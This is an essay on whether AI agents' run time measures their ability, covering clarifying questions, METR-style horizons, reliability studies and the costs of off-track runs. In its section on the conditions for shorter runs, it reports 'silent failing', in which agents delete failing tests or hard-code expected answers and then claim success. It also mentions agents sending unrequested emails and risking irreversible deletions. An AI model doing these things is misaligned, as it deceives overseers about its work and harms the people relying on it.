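The main objection to the argument is that a more capable model should also be better at working out what people want. It can read earlier reports to see which quarters the firm uses, or infer from the rest of a program how a new function should behave. If progress makes a wrong guess ten times as damaging but cuts the chance of one by a factor of 20, the expected damage halves. The best agents would then ask less often and run for longer, and run time would remain about as good a measure as before. Charlie Labs takes a similar position on today's agents, saying they should do their own research and make choices in service of the task.

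Some missing information can indeed be worked out. Pu and colleagues built tasks with gaps by removing pieces of information from complete instructions. They used a language model to score each piece for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it, and gave priority to pieces with a high value of

criticality × (1 − guessability)

This is close to the rule for asking, but it uses criticality instead of the loss and the difficulty of guessing instead of the chance of error. They then ran agents on the resulting tasks to see which gaps mattered. Of 233 versions of office tasks at a simulated software company, agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably inferred what was missing on 15. The other 18 had turned into different tasks that made sense as written.

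Those proportions don't carry over to ordinary requests, because the selection favoured gaps that were important and hard to guess. Newer models may also fill some of the gaps that the agents in these trials could not. But the sorting does show that an agent can find some missing information by looking harder or reasoning better, and can't get the rest from anything it can read.

The reply to the objection rests on that second problem, because some facts are known only to the person. KodeKloud gives the example of why somebody built a server cluster a particular way. If only that person knows the reason, the agent will not find it and "will produce something plausible instead". Where two conventions are equally common and nothing in the files favours either, even the best possible model has a 50% chance of guessing wrong. If a wrong guess costs $400, the expected loss is $200, and better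 reasoning will not reduce it.

Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops itself suggest that a better model could avoid some stops but not others. About 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A better model would still need the user to supply a password or give permission, even if it correctly predicted that the user would approve. However, the largest share of stops, 35%, were to offer the user a choice between approaches. A better model might predict many of those choices correctly, or recognise that the user would be happy with either approach.

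Agents can also gain access to private facts. A firm can write down that it uses fiscal quarters, or an agent can ask once and keep a note. This should reduce questions on routine work, where the same facts come up repeatedly. It helps less on new work, where people may not know what they prefer until they see the options.

Long jobs also contain more guesses. Chi calculates in an essay on Huxiu that an agent with a 99% chance of being right on each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that nothing is corrected along the way, but it shows why a very low chance of error on each guess may still leave a considerable chance of error on the whole job. The agent need not ask a hundred questions, because the rule applies to each guess separately, and most guesses will probably be too harmless if wrong,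 or too likely to be right, to be worth asking about.

### What has to be true

For shorter runs to indicate better agents, several things have to be true together:

- Breakdowns end fewer runs than questions do.
- On enough decisions, the loss from a wrong guess grows faster than the chance of a wrong guess falls.
- People can answer soon enough, and cheaply enough, for the questions to pay.
- Agents can tell which of their guesses are doubtful, so that those that ask more also ask better.
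- The comparison uses average runs on the same long jobs, with agents that work at similar speeds.

The software trainer Jason Gorman disputes the first condition. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that many long runs are cases of "silent failing", in which an agent fails at one part of a job, declares success and carries the errors into the next part. For example, it may delete a failing test or write code that returns the expected answer without calculating it. On this account, failures are still common but no longer end runs. In the model, they would disappear from *f*, and the mean run would lengthen even though the agent had not improved.

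Gorman goes further and says there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long-horizon autonomy anywhere. The Checkly rewrite, which went to paying customers without a production incident, counts against that claim, though it is a single case. The narrower point about silent failure is still another reason to distrust long runs, but it adds little to the argument for reversal, because an agent that does not notice it has failed is unlikely to stop and ask about it.

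The fourth condition raises a similar difficulty, because the agent has to estimate *p* itself to apply the rule for asking. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but incorrect assumptions, while removing the detail could make it easier for them to notice that something was missing. An agent that puts its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 10% will follow the rule correctly but fail to ask when it should, and so will run longer than an agent with an accurate estimate.

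## The case that run time is a poor measure in either direction

The arguments for longer runs and for reversal both rest on run time as evidence about the agent. A third position is that run time depends on so many other things that neither a rise nor a fall is strong evidence about the agent. The argument for reversal avoids this problem by comparing agents of similar speed on the same jobs, but the run lengths that companies publish rarely come from such comparisons.

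### One agent, many run times

If nothing interrupts an agent's work,

run time = *n* × (*g* + *w*) / *k*

where *n* is the number of steps, *g* is the time the model spends writing in each step, *w* is the time it waits for tools, and *k* is the number of agents sharing the work equally.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured these times in 4,265 sessions that 43 developers had with Claude Code and Codex up to June 2026. The average step took 11.5 seconds of writing and 16.8 seconds of tool use. The table rounds these to 12 and 17 seconds and applies them to an invented job of 100 steps.

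| Situation | Unattended run time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 minutes |
| The model writes 2.5 times as fast | 36 minutes |
| Two agents share the work | 24 minutes |
| Tests and other tools take twice as long | 77 minutes |
| The job needs four times as many steps | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| The agent's mistakes quadruple the steps | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| The product requires approval every ten steps | 5 minutes at a time |

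A model's speed can change while its ability stays the same. Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. On the invented job, fast mode shortens the run by only a quarter, because the tests take as long as before.

Run time can understate how much work agents do in parallel. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used agents to predict how human cells respond when researchers suppress particular genes. In one early run, eight agents worked in parallel for 13 hours. If all eight were busy throughout, a single agent would have needed more than four days for the same work. The lead researcher could also send messages during the search, so an unattended stretch could end while the agents kept working.

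An agent takes more steps when a task is harder, but also when it handles the task badly. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Run time alone can't distinguish the agents in the two rows of 3 hours 13 minutes, though one was trusted with a bigger job and the other created most of its own work by failing repeatedly.

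New users can change the average run time even if existing users' runs stay the same length. Suppose a product has 1,000 users whose runs average 20 minutes. A year later, their runs average 24 minutes, but 1,000 new users have joined whose runs average six minutes. If everyone starts the same number of runs, the overall average has fallen to 15 minutes, even though the established users now leave the agent alone for longer.

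Approval settings can have the largest effect on run time. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, and many turn this off as they gain experience. In the example, a run that stops for approval every ten steps becomes nearly ten times as long when the approvals are removed, even though the model and the work are the same. Anthropic concludes that agents' autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

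### A night spent mostly waiting

Waiting for tools can take up most of a long run. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) logs a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. A managing session started a new agent for each feature, and the agents had to test their work on a simulated phone and record a video as proof. The model was thinking or writing for 26% of the time, while the simulator took up about two thirds. A simulator twice as fast would have shortened the run by almost five hours, and a model twice as fast by less than two.

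An AI agent did the timing by reading the transcripts and assigning every second to one category. It counted time in a turn as the model's when no tool was running. If two tools ran at once, the time went to the more expensive kind. The agent estimated that about 10% of the time would be in the wrong category, mostly because of confusion between two kinds of simulator work.

This is one developer's night with one app, but larger samples of coding work also show a lot of waiting. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its completion. Calls lasting more than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time, so a few slow tests can determine how long a run lasts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that tools took 54 to 73% of the time, depending on the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), however, reports that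 the model accounted for 71 to 98% of run time across the benchmarks. In an hour of unattended work, the model may therefore be running for about 15 minutes or for almost 60.

Subtracting waiting time does not fully solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as waiting. *HERA* (2026), a test of an agent that measures quantum devices, excludes the agent's idle time waiting for its operator or for a service to recover, but counts time when a measurement is running as active. By that rule, nearly all of Blahunka's night was active. Usage limits can also cause delays. The research agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) took 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to finish a draft, and in one run the limits added 6.3 hours of waiting.

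Some of the waiting is also useful. Two other models reviewed each of Blahunka's features and found 127 problems, about 36 of them real bugs. The rounds of fixes took a third of the night. Without the reviews, the agents would have finished much sooner but left the bugs in.

### METR's catalogue of measures

If run time is a poor measure of an agent's ability, we need another. In July 2026 METR published a note defining the main ways to measure that ability when one knows how the agent's score, *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*), and a person's score, *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), rise with the resources used, *x*. These resources can be money, text processed or time. The note does not generally recommend one measure over another.

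Two invented curves show how the measures differ. Suppose a person earns one point for every $10 spent (*s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = *x*/10), while the agent earns points faster at first but gains less from each extra dollar than from the one before (*s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = 2√*x*).

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | What the agent scores on a given budget | 20 points for $100 |
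| Spending at a fixed score | The least the agent needs to reach a given score | $225 for 30 points |
| Human-equivalent spending | What a person would need to match the agent's score | $200 for an agent given $100 |
| Expenditure horizon | The highest equal budget at which the agent at least matches the person | $400 |
| Greatest saving | The largest difference between the person's cost and the agent's for the same score | $100 |
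| Relative cost | The person's cost divided by the agent's at a fixed score | 4 at 10 points, 1.3 at 30 points |

METR's published time horizon resembles human-equivalent spending but is simpler, because it counts each task only as passed or failed. METR notes that using the agent's full score is statistically more efficient, but this requires measuring how people's scores rise with effort. Some comparisons with people also stop working once agents outperform them at every budget. The expenditure horizon then has no finite value, though the relative cost remains usable.

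In this framework, working time counts against an agent. A longer run is good only if the extra time raises the score, and an agent that reaches the same score sooner is better. Companies do almost the opposite when they present their longest runs as achievements.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) objects to measures based on human completion time because they mix the difficulty of a task with differences in people's ability. It instead defines an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which the agent succeeds above a set rate. This measure rewards reliability on hard tasks but, like METR's horizon, doesn't necessarily test whether an agent notices that an instruction is incomplete.

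The required success rate matters too. METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability with the formula −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, while going from 40% to 45% adds about 0.04. If an agent may decline tasks, the evaluation must also record how many it attempted, because an agent that attempts only ten easy tasks out of a hundred and gets them all right would otherwise appear perfect.

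### Whether counting human inputs is any better

The most direct replacement for run time is the number of times a person has to step in, which model speed and slow tests do not affect. But it seems to share the flaw in run time raised in the argument for reversal, since a useful question counts against the agent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose two such measures in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. One is the total number of human interventions on tasks the agent completes. The other, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each. The interventions counted are approvals for actions that a security system cannot show to be safe, and the researchers note that even an all-knowing agent would need some approvals.

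The same formulas can count clarifying questions as interventions. Suppose two agents each get ten tasks, four of which lack a detail that only the user knows. The first agent asks one question on each of those four and completes all ten. The second guesses wrongly on all four and completes six. Judged by the number of interventions, the second agent looks better, with none against four. Judged by the share of tasks completed without help, they tie at 60%. Only the share completed with at most one intervention shows that the first agent did better, at 100% against 60%. A count of human inputs alone has the same flaw as run time, but a count tied to completed work can avoid it.

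The month-long cell project shows how much a count of human inputs can miss. Wang and colleagues report that its largest gain followed a request from the researcher, who had noticed that one of the six parts of the official score was stuck at zero. Without that request, the count would have been lower and the project would have looked more autonomous.

Regulators of self-driving cars had a similar problem. California used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included "precautionary or routine interventions", and that the state now counts takeovers in response to a system failure instead. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the state also counts hard braking and vehicles that stop and cannot continue.

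A similar distinction could apply to the input people give agents. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes agents for materials science, separates corrections that people make once and save for later runs from the steering that every run needs. If an agent asks which quarters a firm uses and keeps the answer, that question would then count as set-up.

Another solution is to subtract the burden on people from the value of the work. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that in effect equals *U* − λ*P*, where *U* is the net value the agent delivers, *P* is the human oversight it needs and λ is the weight given to oversight. A question raises the score only if it adds more to *U* than λ times the oversight it requires. This is the rule for when to ask, *p* × *L* > *c*, in another form. Somebody still has to choose λ, and a firm whose staff are always in meetings will want a higher λ than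 one whose staff can answer at once.

### Permission, overreach and giving up

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a privilege that an organisation grants within budgets for money, risk and human attention, rather than as the number of hours a system can run. By this definition, an agent that may change a live customer database has more autonomy than one that may only edit a copy, however long either works. This measure favours agents that firms can trust with more serious actions, but it does not show how well they carry out those actions. An agent's formal settings can also understate its autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that this happens if people approve everything as a formality, and suggests planting faulty proposals to see whether reviewers catch them.

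A score can also penalise both unwanted actions and giving up. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used such a score in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* to test assistants on errands such as shopping and booking, in a simulated world with invented businesses and a simulated user. They work for Wajo AI, which sells Fo, the assistant that scored highest.

Some tasks contained traps. In one, the user writes "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but has not authorised the assistant to send it. The assistant should ask for permission, and the user then says no. In the matched control, the user says yes and the assistant must send the draft, so an assistant cannot do well by always refusing to act. Separate errands contained setbacks that could lead the assistant to stop early.

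Fo completed 71% of the errands, compared with 50 to 64% for three general models given a one-sentence instruction. It avoided unwanted actions in 94% of the trap runs, compared with 59 to 75% for the general models. On the controls, Fo went ahead 91% of the time and the general models 94 to 95%. The user replied to Fo more often on the trap tasks, 0.82 times per run compared with 0.23 to 0.50, so a ranking by fewest human inputs alone would have put Fo below all three models.

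The company wrote both the product and the test, so the size of Fo's lead should be treated with caution. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, though Olieslagers and colleagues excluded the runs where this changed a grade. The simulated user also replied to progress reports as readily as to questions, so the reply counts are rough. More importantly for the choice of measure, the test counts replies but does not penalize them. On the controls, where the answer was always yes, Fo still drew 0.42 replies per run, at least twice as many as any of the general models.

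The assistant's good behavior also came partly from its guardrails. With them on, the model still decided to send much the same unrequested emails as without them, but the guardrails held the messages back and the assistant then asked the user. Like run time, the result therefore describes the whole product rather than the model alone. Even a test that gives an agent credit for asking can depend on how a decision is presented. In *DelegationBench* (2026), equivalent versions of the same decision changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

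### What run time is still good for

All these replacements take work. Wajo had to build a world of websites and inboxes, and METR's curves require scores from people at different levels of effort. Run time takes almost no effort to record, because Claude Code and Codex save a log of each session by default, with a timestamp for every event. Defenders of run time can accept most of the objections and still want to record it alongside results.

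*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write apps, reports run time together with the share of tasks completed, because a run that fails early does less work and can look fast. It also compares times only within the same computing environment. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) includes run time in a broader score for organisations, but it counts only active hours and uses a logarithm so that very long runs do not dominate. If hours were the only input and had a weight of one, a 20-hour run would add about 4.4 times as much to the score as a one-hour run. However, this part of the score still rises with hours spent on the wrong thing.

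Run time is most informative when the tasks, tools and approval settings stay the same and somebody checks the results. Blahunka's breakdown of the night, rather than its length, showed that the simulator was the bottleneck, so he gave each agent its own and had two features built at once. He reports that the next run produced twice as many features.

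## Why agents failed so often, and whether long tasks still defeat them

The argument for reversal assumes that agents now rarely break down. Developers have removed some causes of breakdown but not others, so the assumption may hold for only some kinds of failure.

### What used to stop an agent

Everything an agent reads or does during a run takes up room in its context window, and the model's performance declines well before the window is full. *Long-running Agents* (2026), an essay on how engineers keep agents running, gives the example of an agent that reintroduces a bug it fixed nine turns earlier.

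When the context window filled up or the program crashed, the next session started with nothing. The essay repeats Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each with no memory of the shift before. An agent might spend four hours on 200 documents, hit an error on the next one and have to start over because it had saved nothing.

Prabaker and Wilson recalled that agents also accepted their own unfinished work, so a run could end with only 30% of the job done. Some agents instead kept trying the same repair. A model chooses its next step by reading the record of its earlier ones, so a record full of attempts at one repair can lead it to try it again.

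Most of the remedies are in the software around the model. A new session begins by reading files of plans and progress notes, much like the ones Choi wrote, and a log of every action lets a new machine resume the work after a crash. The simplest arrangement, called the Ralph loop, is a short script that takes the next unfinished task from a list, starts an agent with an empty context window, runs the tests, records the result and repeats, so no single session has to hold the whole job. Anthropic found that summarising the conversation was not enough for very long jobs, so its software closes the session and starts a new one from a handoff file.

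These remedies are much better at keeping an agent running than at making its results correct. Repeated summaries can also drop details of the goal, so an agent that never breaks down may gradually start working on something slightly different.

### Small errors over many steps

Even an agent with perfect memory has to get a long series of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is

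success = *p*^*n*

If *p* is 99%, the agent completes ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps 37%, as Chi Jianqiang calculated for decisions. At the average pace in the TraceLab sessions, a hundred steps take less than an hour.

One mistake can spoil the work that builds on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematics results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

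The formula leaves out recovery. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of success over *n* steps becomes

success = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^*n*

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right the first time, the results are:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
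|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Repairing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as making a tenth as many. Poor self-checking was therefore probably the most damaging early fault, because an agent can't repair mistakes it doesn't detect. This is also why good tests can so greatly extend how long an agent can usefully run, without any change to the model.

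Repairs also take steps, which the formula ignores, so an agent that recovers well will run longer and succeed more often. For some mistakes, *r* is close to zero. If the agent has misread the request, it will probably write tests based on the same misreading, and they will pass.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this reasoning into a model of METR's data in May 2025, in the half-life essay on Forethought's site. He assumed that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far the agent has got. Completing a task of *a* + *b* minutes then means completing *a* minutes of work and, independently, another *b* minutes. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*,

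*S*(*a* + *b*) = *S*(*a*) × *S*(*b*)

The only smoothly falling curves with this property are exponentials, *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the constant failure rate. If *T* is the length at which success is 50%, then *h* = ln 2 / *T*, and the curve becomes

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

The 50% horizon is thus a half-life, like a radioactive substance's. An agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, 12.5% of three-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, that is why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

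Ord measured *t* as the time a person would need for the work, so his failure rate must be converted to get a rate per hour of the agent's running time. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would reach a one-hour half-life after running for 15 minutes.

The model also predicts that the horizon at success rate *p* is ln *p* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it at 80%, a seventh at 90%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Ord calculated that if the horizon doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If the doubling time is now nearer 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the lag would be about 22 months.

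The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons also supported the model. They were almost identical, at 212 and 213 days, as they would be if the failure rate were halving at every task length. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are series of steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

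People's success rates fell more slowly than the curve predicts. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves, or that the result might simply reflect differences in ability among the testers. In that case, the more able testers would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer, so the average would fall more slowly than any one person's success rate.

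### A failure rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to describe how long machines and patients last. Written so that *T* is still the 50% horizon, it is

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The extra number, *k*, sets how the failure rate changes with length. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Above 1 the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next part.

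Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the failure rate by about 7% at *k* = 0.9, by 24% at 0.6 and by 35% at 0.37.

The table shows what these values mean for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses METR's S-shaped curve with a steepness *b* of 1.

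| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 6 minutes | 93% | 92% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 2 hours | 25% | 27% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Success at 8 hours | 0.4% | 1% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 36 seconds |

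An agent with a low *k* has a real chance of completing eight hours of work, but it also fails more often on short tasks that should be easy.

In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded by the finding that every model's *k* was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He said the models' values clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range. He also pointed out that *k*, which sets the shape of the curve, had hardly changed as models improved. Progress had come from a lower failure rate at every task length.

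Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception. Its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, a gap that a *k* closer to the human value would explain. But its estimated *k* was close to the other models'. Ord said he was puzzled, and attributed the result to how little data there is for any single model.

METR's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, allow a rough check. Its 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Ord's original curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts a third, and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.7 predicts a fifth. But both horizons come from METR's own fitted curve, so the comparison shows only that the newer model has not gone back to a constant failure rate.

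The data don't show which curve is right at the extremes. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's curve fitted about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". In the table's human column, the Weibull implies that a person who succeeds at hour-long programming tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a twenty-fifth of a second. That can't be right, which is a reason to distrust the Weibull at the extremes.

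METR's times describe tasks, not runs, so Hamilton was comparing short tasks with long ones, not the first hour of a run with the fifth. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rate stayed constant within each kind of task, just as a mixture of more and less able people would. Suppose the agent fails 0.1 times per hour of work on half of all tasks and twice per hour on the other half. Its average success would be 52% on one-hour tasks and 42% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 52% at one hour would give 27% at two.

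METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that differences in task difficulty explain at least part of why agents become less likely to fail as a run continues. Among tasks of similar length, the model always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third. When an agent enters its fifth hour, either it has become steadier or the job was probably easy. Both are somewhat reassuring, but if the job was easy, the long run is only weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

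### The same task, several times over

METR's curves describe success averaged over many tasks. Someone leaving an agent unattended also needs to know whether it will behave the same way tomorrow as it did today. Princeton's *Key Findings* summarises a study of this kind of reliability, covering 24 months of model development and tasks ranging from structured customer service to open-ended reasoning over many steps. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the structured tasks and barely on the open-ended ones, even for the latest models.

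| Dimension | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result at similar cost | Low, with little progress |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults and with rewording | Good with faults, very uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence tracks its success | Better on average, but not for telling tasks apart |
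| Safety | Whether the agent avoids harmful errors | Fewer violations, but wrong charges and refunds persist |

An agent can look much better in a demonstration than in daily use because its results are inconsistent. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, called pass@3, is over 99%, but the chance that all three succeed is 51%. The Princeton researchers found a wide gap of this kind for every model they tested. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they have more ways of solving a problem and do not always use the same one.

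The finding on predictability bears most directly on whether agents will know when to stop. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration improved in recent models, but the ability to distinguish the tasks an agent will solve from those it won't got better on some benchmarks and worse on others. The argument for reversal depends on agents being able to tell which of their guesses are doubtful, and this is evidence that better models don't acquire that ability automatically.

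Some of the apparent unreliability came from faulty grading. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks whose grading they had verified, scores for safety and predictability improved almost everywhere. They also argue that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work somebody reviews, but that an agent handling refunds alone with 90% success and unpredictable failures is unacceptable.

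### What OpenAI's researchers got back

The best recent evidence on ordinary work comes from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by estimated human working time:

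| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better choices of task could account for some of the gain.

The figures can also be used to test the curves. The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so if the failure rate were constant, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the square of the rate on the shorter ones, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. Calculated from the middle of each band, *k* is about 0.45 in both months, which is closer to Hamilton's value for people than to his values for models. The most likely reason is selection, since a researcher will probably hand over a full day's work only if it looks suitable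 for an agent. Extended to shorter tasks, the October curve reaches 80% success at about ten minutes, close to Naam's central estimate for OpenAI.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Both trends can hold, because agents can improve quickly on tasks they used to fail more than half the time and still keep failing some easier ones. That pattern would be consistent with a low and unchanging *k*.

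Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor a training run for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report in the same series, adds that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance at several teams' help sessions had fallen, and one team had stopped holding them.

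Monitoring probably suits agents because each check of the logs is fairly independent of the last, so one mistake doesn't ruin the later checks. Serving code has many parts that must work together, and a fault in one can break the others. A monitoring agent may run all night only because the training run does, and the length of its unattended run has little to do with its high success rate.

Some of the remaining 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October succeeded after a researcher stepped in. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. An intervention might be a rescue or just one piece of information that the agent lacked, and a rate of unaided success excludes the task either way.

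OpenAI used an AI system to classify task outcomes for its September report and left out the uncertain ones. It updated this method for the November comparison. The rates don't capture some problems raised in interviews. According to The Rundown AI, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

### Where failure is now rare

Well-built coding agents, at least, now rarely break down for technical reasons. The Princeton researchers found that most models handle technical faults gracefully. Full context windows and lost memory used to end runs, but agents now deal with them using saved plans, fresh sessions and action logs. Agents also seem to fail rarely on short tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check.

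Training is one reason for that pattern. According to Newsroom America, developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to show. Tests also help an agent find and repair its mistakes during a run, which makes *r* high. Without them, the agent has to rely on its own judgment of its work. Models did badly on the judgment tasks in METR's November update, which have no such tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

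Agents often fail at ordinary professional work that takes several hours. In monitoring, the best of the categories OpenAI reported, they finished only four in five requests without help, and in serving code only one in four. Their record has improved since March, but a colleague with the same record would not be considered reliable.

So the first condition for reversal, that breakdowns end fewer runs than questions do, may already hold for coding agents, but partly because, as Gorman said, many of the remaining failures no longer stop the agent. According to The Rundown AI, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day in October, when they finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

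## What it costs when a long run goes off track

The argument that longer runs will stop being better holds only if losses from runs that go off track grow faster than wrong guesses become rarer. Wasted computing and the time people spend checking and undoing the agent's work build up by the hour. Harm to outsiders and irreversible actions depend much more on what the agent has permission to do than on how long it runs.

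### Losses that build up by the hour

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a run, separates an agent's context from the changes it has made in the world. People can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text. They can reverse only some of the agent's changes to files, databases and accounts, and they cannot recover the computing and time the run has used.

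Suppose an agent costs $30 an hour to run, and a person paid $80 an hour needs 15 minutes to check and discard each hour of its output. Each hour off track then costs $50, and an eight-hour night costs $400. Suppose the agent can also delete a customer database, which would cost the firm $20,000. The deletion costs the same whenever it happens, but a longer run gives the agent more chances to make that mistake. If the chance is 0.1% per hour, the expected loss is $20 for a one-hour run and about $160 for an eight-hour run.

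| Loss | Effect of a longer run | Effect of wider permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing | Grows in proportion | Small |
| People's time to review and undo | Grows at least in proportion | More places to check and repair |
| Harm to outside parties | More chances of harm | Determine what harm is possible |
| Actions nobody can undo | More chances, and more work built on early mistakes | Determine which actions are possible |

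The time people spend fixing a run that went off track can grow faster than the length of the run, because later work builds on earlier work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes decline to act, points out that an early irreversible action limits what can be corrected later. The damage from such an action therefore includes everything the agent later does because of it.

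Undoing a mistake also becomes harder once other people have worked on the same files, and the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more good work a simple restore may destroy. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several ways of reversing an agent's edit. If a colleague had since changed the file, restoring the saved copy wiped out the colleague's changes too. A program that merged the versions kept those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

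Hourly losses need not grow as agents improve. If a new model does the same job twice as fast at the same hourly price, a wrong version wastes half as much computing, and the agent can produce the right version sooner. The burden of review is more likely to grow, because a faster agent gives people more to read per hour. Teams that leave most reviewing to other agents avoid much of that burden, provided those agents can recognise when the work is off track.

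### Large losses in a few seconds

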